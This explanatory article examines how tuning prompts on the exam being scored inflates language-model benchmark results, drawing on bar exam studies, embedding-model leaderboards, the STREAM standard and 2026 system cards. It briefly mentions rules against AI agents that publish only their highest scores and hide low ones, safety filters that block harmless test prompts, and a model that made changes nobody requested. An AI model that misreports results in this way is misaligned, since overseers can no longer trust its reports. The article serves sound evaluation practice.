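The later paper provides a rough check by reporting that GPT-3.5 scored 45.1% on a newer practice exam, about 5 points below its average with the winning prompt on the old one. Katz and colleagues point out that the new figure is an average over prompts and settings, and that the exams may differ in difficulty. The averaging is a weaker explanation if GPT-3.5 took the new exam with the same two prompts as GPT-4, since both, like the winning prompt, asked for a top-three ranking. Chance could also explain the drop, because the difference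 between results on two 200-question exams has a standard error of about 5 points at these scores.

#### Reporting the average instead of the best

For GPT-4, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues switched to reporting the average over all their runs, which was 75.7% on the multiple-choice section. They did not pick the best prompt or temperature, so that choice could not inflate the score, even though there was only one exam. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the best combination would have raised the total bar exam score from 297 to "298 or higher" out of 400, so reporting the average lowered the total very little.

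They handled the essays differently. According to the earlier version, they tried "a variety of prompts, hyperparameter settings, and question formatting techniques" and found that both GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave more detailed answers when asked one part of a question at a time. They used that format for the published essay scores. The exam had six essay questions, and they describe no separate set for these trials, so the essay scores may be somewhat inflated. The effect is probably small, because going part by part also worked better on the olympiad. A larger source of uncertainty is that two of the researchers assigned the scores themselves.

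An average also depends on which prompts go into it. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez's retest, found no significant difference between the two original prompts, which were similar and differed mainly in whether the model had to justify its ranking. But when Martínez compared a bare prompt with one that included solved examples, the scores differed by almost 9 points, and the original average fell about halfway between them.

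An evaluator who reports on the tuning exam should describe every prompt, give the number of runs and publish all the scores, along with the average and the best. Readers can then estimate the inflation from the number of prompts and the length of the exam, unless the evaluator read the mistakes and wrote hints into the prompt. Disclosure is enough for an early look at a new model, or when the result is far from any threshold. GPT-3.5 scored 50.3%, well below the roughly 60% needed to pass, so removing a few points of inflation would not have changed the conclusion.

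### Choosing between the options

If a closely related exam exists, borrowing its method usually takes the least effort. An evaluator can combine this with waiting for a new exam by tuning on last year's. Cross-validation is better when the format is unusual and a program can do all the tuning. The table compares the options for an evaluator who cares about both tuning and contamination.

| Option | Inflation from tuning | Contamination | Main cost | When to prefer it |
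|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow a method | None | Still possible | The score may be too low if the formats differ | A similar exam is available, or the claim is only that the model reaches a certain level |
| Rotate within one exam | None, if every choice is repeated in each round | Still possible | Nobody can use mistakes from the whole exam to improve the prompt | There is a fixed list of prompts or an automatic optimizer |
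| Write a second exam | None on the new exam | Avoided until the new questions leak | Many hours of expert work, and doubt about equal difficulty | Many people rely on an old public test |
| Wait for the next sitting | None, if the method is frozen first | Unlikely, if the model is older than the exam | Months of delay, and often few questions | The exam recurs and the result isn't urgent |
| Report the best score on the tuning exam | Present, but readers can sometimes estimate it | Still possible | The score is too high by an uncertain amount | The work is exploratory, or the result is far from the threshold |
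| Report the average over all prompts | None, if nobody chose the prompts by their scores | Still possible | The score is lower than the best prompt could achieve | There are a few reasonable prompts and no need to find the best one |

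## How to check a published exam score

A reader with only the published report can't look through the evaluator's logs or rerun a private exam. But if the report includes a few numbers, the reader can judge whether tuning affected the score and roughly by how much.

### What the report has to disclose

| Item | Use for the reader |
|---|---|
| Which exam the evaluators tuned on, which one they held out, and the length of each | Shows which score may be inflated and how large the chance errors are |
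| The number of methods they tried, including failed ones | Allows an estimate of inflation if they tuned on the exam they report |
| Whether they ran the holdout exam once, with a method they had already frozen | Shows whether the holdout score can be trusted as a fair estimate |
| Any reruns, with the reason and the scores before and after | Shows whether the evaluators repaired a fault or tried again |
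| The scores on both exams | Allows a test of the gap between them |
| The score of a plain, untuned prompt on both exams | Helps to separate inflation from a difference in difficulty |

OpenAI's GPT-4 report leaves out the number of methods and the nonholdout scores. Research on automated software engineering has similar gaps. In the survey *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), about 88% of participants wanted papers to describe their prompts, and several complained that authors often don't explain how they developed, tuned or selected those prompts.

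The count of methods tried should include repeated runs of the same prompt. *RSI-Master* (2026), which sets rules for AI agents that run experiments to improve models, lists publishing only the highest score and hiding low-scoring repeats as violations.

Readers also need the frozen method, including how it treats refusals. When outside testers ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, safety filters blocked some harmless-looking test prompts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers using the API could count a blocked prompt as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. So two honest testers could publish different scores for the same exam.

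Dates help show that the method came before the test. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) has a dated log for one of its studies. An entry from November 2 records the freeze and the registration with OSF, a public registry, and lists statements in the frozen plan that had gone out of date. An entry from November 7 gives the hash of a file that the researchers logged before the first test call.

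### Testing the gap between the two scores

Suppose a report gives 88% on a nonholdout exam of 60 questions and 78% on a holdout exam of 60. Both scores contain chance error, and the errors are independent because the questions are different. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 60 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 60) ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 percentage points. The ten-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. If the exams were equally hard and tuning had inflated nothing, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would appear about 14% of the time. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from −3 to 23 points, so this is weak evidence of overfitting.

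With 600 questions in each exam, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the interval narrows to between 6 and 14 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a million.

At these scores, a ten-point gap is significant at the usual 5% level if each exam has at least about 107 questions. A five-point gap, such as 88% against 83%, needs about 380 questions in each. By the earlier rough estimate, choosing the best of thirty attempts on an 80-question exam inflates the score by 4.5 points, and most exams are too short to detect a gap that small. A reader who finds no significant gap therefore can't conclude that tuning didn't inflate the score.

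A small gap between the holdout and nonholdout scores doesn't prove that the evaluators kept the holdout exam unseen. If they secretly tuned on both exams, both scores would rise by similar amounts and the gap would be close to zero. Comparing the scores can detect only fitting to the nonholdout exam. To rule out misuse of the holdout exam, readers need other evidence, such as a registered method or an outside organization that kept the questions.

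The calculation should use the number of questions, even if the model answered each one several times. AI 800-3, a report by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Repeated attempts mainly improve the estimate of benchmark accuracy.

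### Correcting for a harder exam

The holdout exam may be harder. As with a newly written exam, a reader can check this if the report gives scores on both exams for a plain prompt that the evaluators chose before tuning.

In the example, the tuned method gets 53 of the 60 nonholdout questions right and 47 of the 60 holdout questions. The table shows three possible results for the plain prompt.

| Plain prompt, nonholdout | Plain prompt, holdout | Gain from tuning, nonholdout | Gain from tuning, holdout | Difference between the gains |
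|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 41 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 47 | 44 | 6 | 3 | 3 questions (5 points) |
| 47 | 47 | 6 | 0 | 6 questions (10 points) |

If the plain prompt gets 41 holdout questions right, the holdout exam is harder by about six questions. That accounts for the whole gap, and tuning helped equally on both exams. If the plain prompt gets 47 right on both exams, they are about equally hard, and none of the gain from tuning carried over to the holdout exam. If it gets 44 holdout questions right, half the gap comes from difficulty and the rest looks like inflation.

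These best estimates are noisy. Suppose the plain prompt and the tuned method give different results on ten questions in each exam, or 20 in total. The standard error of the difference between the gains is roughly the square root of 20, or 4.5 questions, which equals 7.5 points. Even the ten-point difference in the last row is only 1.3 standard errors. The correction removes a bias, but it adds noise unless the plain prompt and the tuned method give the same result on most questions. In this example, the corrected estimate is more precise than the uncorrected gap only if fewer than 17 questions changed in total. With 600 questions in each exam and the same proportions, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and the last row would be strong evidence.

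The gains can also differ without overfitting. For example, if tuning fixed the model's trouble with "EXCEPT" questions and the nonholdout exam happened to contain more of them, the gain on that exam would be larger.

Other models' scores on both exams can also show that one is harder than the other. NIST used a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each question, and tried it on the answers of 22 language models to three benchmarks.

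### Comparing a score with other plausible prompts

Many reports give only one score. If the model and the questions are public, an outsider can run the exam with many reasonable prompts and see where the published score falls among the resulting scores.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) did this for embedding models in *One prompt is not enough*. Embedding models turn a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that a search program can find texts with similar meanings. Many also take a short instruction along with the text. On MTEB, a public leaderboard, each model runs with one instruction per task, and developers can supply their own.

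The researchers tested six open models on eleven English tasks, such as finding relevant passages and judging the sentiment of tweets. They had three language models each write 15 instructions for every task, then removed near-duplicates, which left 38 to 45 per task. Most models' published scores tended to be above their median score with these instructions. But the three BGE models' published scores were far below their usual range on several tasks, including tweet sentiment.

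The choice of instruction could also affect the ranking. According to the paper's main text, BGE-large would rise from fifth to third if it used its best instruction and the others kept theirs. But in the appendix, which reports results from repeatedly resampling the tasks and prompts, its average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9. Any of the six models could rank first if it had its best instruction and all the others had their worst, but developers can't choose their rivals' instructions on the leaderboard.

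#### What the comparison can show about intent

A developer can get an above-median score by trying forty instructions and publishing the best result, or by writing one good instruction and trying no others. A reader can't tell which happened from the published score alone. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call selectively reporting a favorable prompt "prompt hacking", and note that it "need not be intentional", since a developer may keep the prompt that worked best during development.

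The default instructions in the appendix suggest that little of this was deliberate tuning for one model. The Qwen3, E5 and KaLM models come from different developers but use the same wording on nearly every task, for example "Retrieve text based on user query." The developers probably didn't each find that wording by searching for their own model's best score. The models may score well with these instructions because the instructions are clear, or because the developers trained the models with similar ones. The BGE models used a single instruction about searching for passages on all eleven tasks, even for classifying tweets. That probably explains their low scores, and a developer tuning for the leaderboard would probably have changed it.

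An above-median score isn't necessarily inflated, because the chosen instruction may be better than the alternatives. Testing the instructions on new questions would show whether it is. If tasks were independent, a randomly chosen instruction would beat the median on at least nine of eleven tasks only about 3% of the time. Such a result is evidence against a random choice, but it is weak evidence about motive, because nobody chooses instructions at random. Better evidence of motive would be a record of the instructions a developer tried, or unusual wording that helped the developer's own model on many tasks but didn't help other models.

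### The STREAM reporting standard

Reporting standards could make such checks less necessary, but they are still new. In early 2026, NIST called for comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and wrote in the call that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

One of the most detailed reporting standards covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. For each criterion, a report gets no credit, half credit for meeting a stated minimum, or full credit. Information counts only if it is in the report itself. The table gives the criteria that matter most for checking a score.

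| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Number of questions the model answered | If these were part of a longer test, its length and how the evaluators chose the part |
| Elicitation | How the evaluators prompted the model, sampled its answers and gave it tools | Much more detail, including how they designed the prompts, the token limit and the temperature |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | The number of runs as well |
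| Other test conditions | Results under major variations, or a statement that there were none | Summary statistics for each variation, or the reason for not testing any |

The last criterion helps prevent selective reporting, because a developer that tested several setups can't publish only the most convenient one. STREAM also requires developers to disclose changes to a test's recommended format. Such a change can hide a difference between models. On a virology test, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers had the models identify all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

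That example comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped to write STREAM. They applied it to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none gave full details of elicitation for any test. They suggest that developers may be withholding details to protect commercial secrets or to avoid helping attackers, and recommend showing the details to an independent party that can vouch for them.

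None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers whether the evaluators tuned their method on the questions they scored. A developer could mention this when describing how it designed the prompts, but it could also meet the standard without separating the tuning questions from the scored ones. In the standard's example of good elicitation reporting, the evaluators test prompts on "a representative subset of items" and revise the prompts repeatedly, but it's unclear whether they leave those items out of the final score.

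This omission matters less for danger tests than for ordinary exams, because an inflated score on a danger test makes a model look more dangerous and leads to more caution. A reader checking an ordinary exam score should add the question about tuning to STREAM's list.

### What developers disclose now

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. It lists "splits & holdouts" among the things evaluators should report, but its database has no count of how often they do. The database does track more basic settings, and the temperature is missing for 93.9% of results and the output limit for 95.6%. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In those pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' entries. The field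 for a preregistration link was always empty.

These figures may overstate the secrecy because Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards, test software and community contributions, so their database could omit settings that a developer gives only in a long PDF. Two such documents from September 2026 show what a patient reader can find.

#### Anthropic's September card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports capability scores as averages over five attempts at maximum reasoning effort with default sampling settings, unless otherwise noted. Anthropic admits that some source texts for the June 2026 mathematics problems may have been in the training data.

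In its sections on coding, mathematics and search, Anthropic doesn't name a tuning set or a matching holdout set for its test methods, or say how many methods it tried. It may have done little tuning, since many of these tests come with a fixed setup. If so, Anthropic could confirm it in one sentence.

Anthropic does describe one change it tried and rejected. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, Fable 5.1 lost marks for making changes nobody had requested. An instruction to be brief reduced the problem, but Anthropic kept to the official test and published the scores without the instruction. That is good practice, although Anthropic also quotes the score at medium effort, where the model did best, rather than at the usual maximum. The card includes a graph of the scores at all five effort levels. Choosing the best of five equally good levels on 150 questions would inflate a score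 of 64% by about 2 points if the sampling errors at different levels had a correlation of 0.8.

The error bars also need checking, because they may be too small for estimating performance on new tasks. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks. The usual formula gives about the same range if each of the 660 or 990 attempts counts as a separate question. But a score of 56% on 66 tasks could have a standard error of up to 6 points as an estimate of performance on new tasks. Anthropic points out that most of the uncertainty on a related benchmark comes from the tasks.

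#### OpenAI's September card

The sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on safe responses and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) also name no exam for tuning the test method and don't give the number of methods tried. They use the term "held-out" to mean held out from training. Half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. This checks whether the safety training works against unfamiliar attacks, not whether the evaluators fitted their test method to the questions. Readers need to know what the developer held out, and from which stage of the work.

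OpenAI also says that it built some safety tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures were bad luck and wouldn't recur on similar cases, so choosing cases this way lowers the older models' scores, just as picking the best prompt raises a score. Part of GPT-6 Astra's lead over its predecessors on these tests may come from that selection.

The card's change log also lists a correction. On September 22, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because of a "misconfiguration". OpenAI did not include the size of the change in the log entry.

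| Disclosure | Anthropic: coding, mathematics and search | OpenAI: safe responses and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Exam used to tune the method | Not stated | Not stated |
| Holdout exam for the method | Not stated | Not stated, but some attacks held out from training |
| Number of methods tried | Not stated, but scores at several effort levels | Not stated |

#### A pair of scores

An earlier Anthropic card, from June 2026, comes closer to reporting two exams. According to the website Agentpedia, the card gives two results for Claude Fable 5 on a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. The model met every grading criterion on 16.9% of the public tasks, which Anthropic ran with its own software, and on 13.3% of the tasks Harvey had held out.

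The gap of 3.6 points could come from tuning, harder tasks, different software or chance. With 200 tasks in each set, for example, the standard error of the gap would also be about 3.6 points. Running a plain prompt on both sets with the same software would help to separate these explanations.
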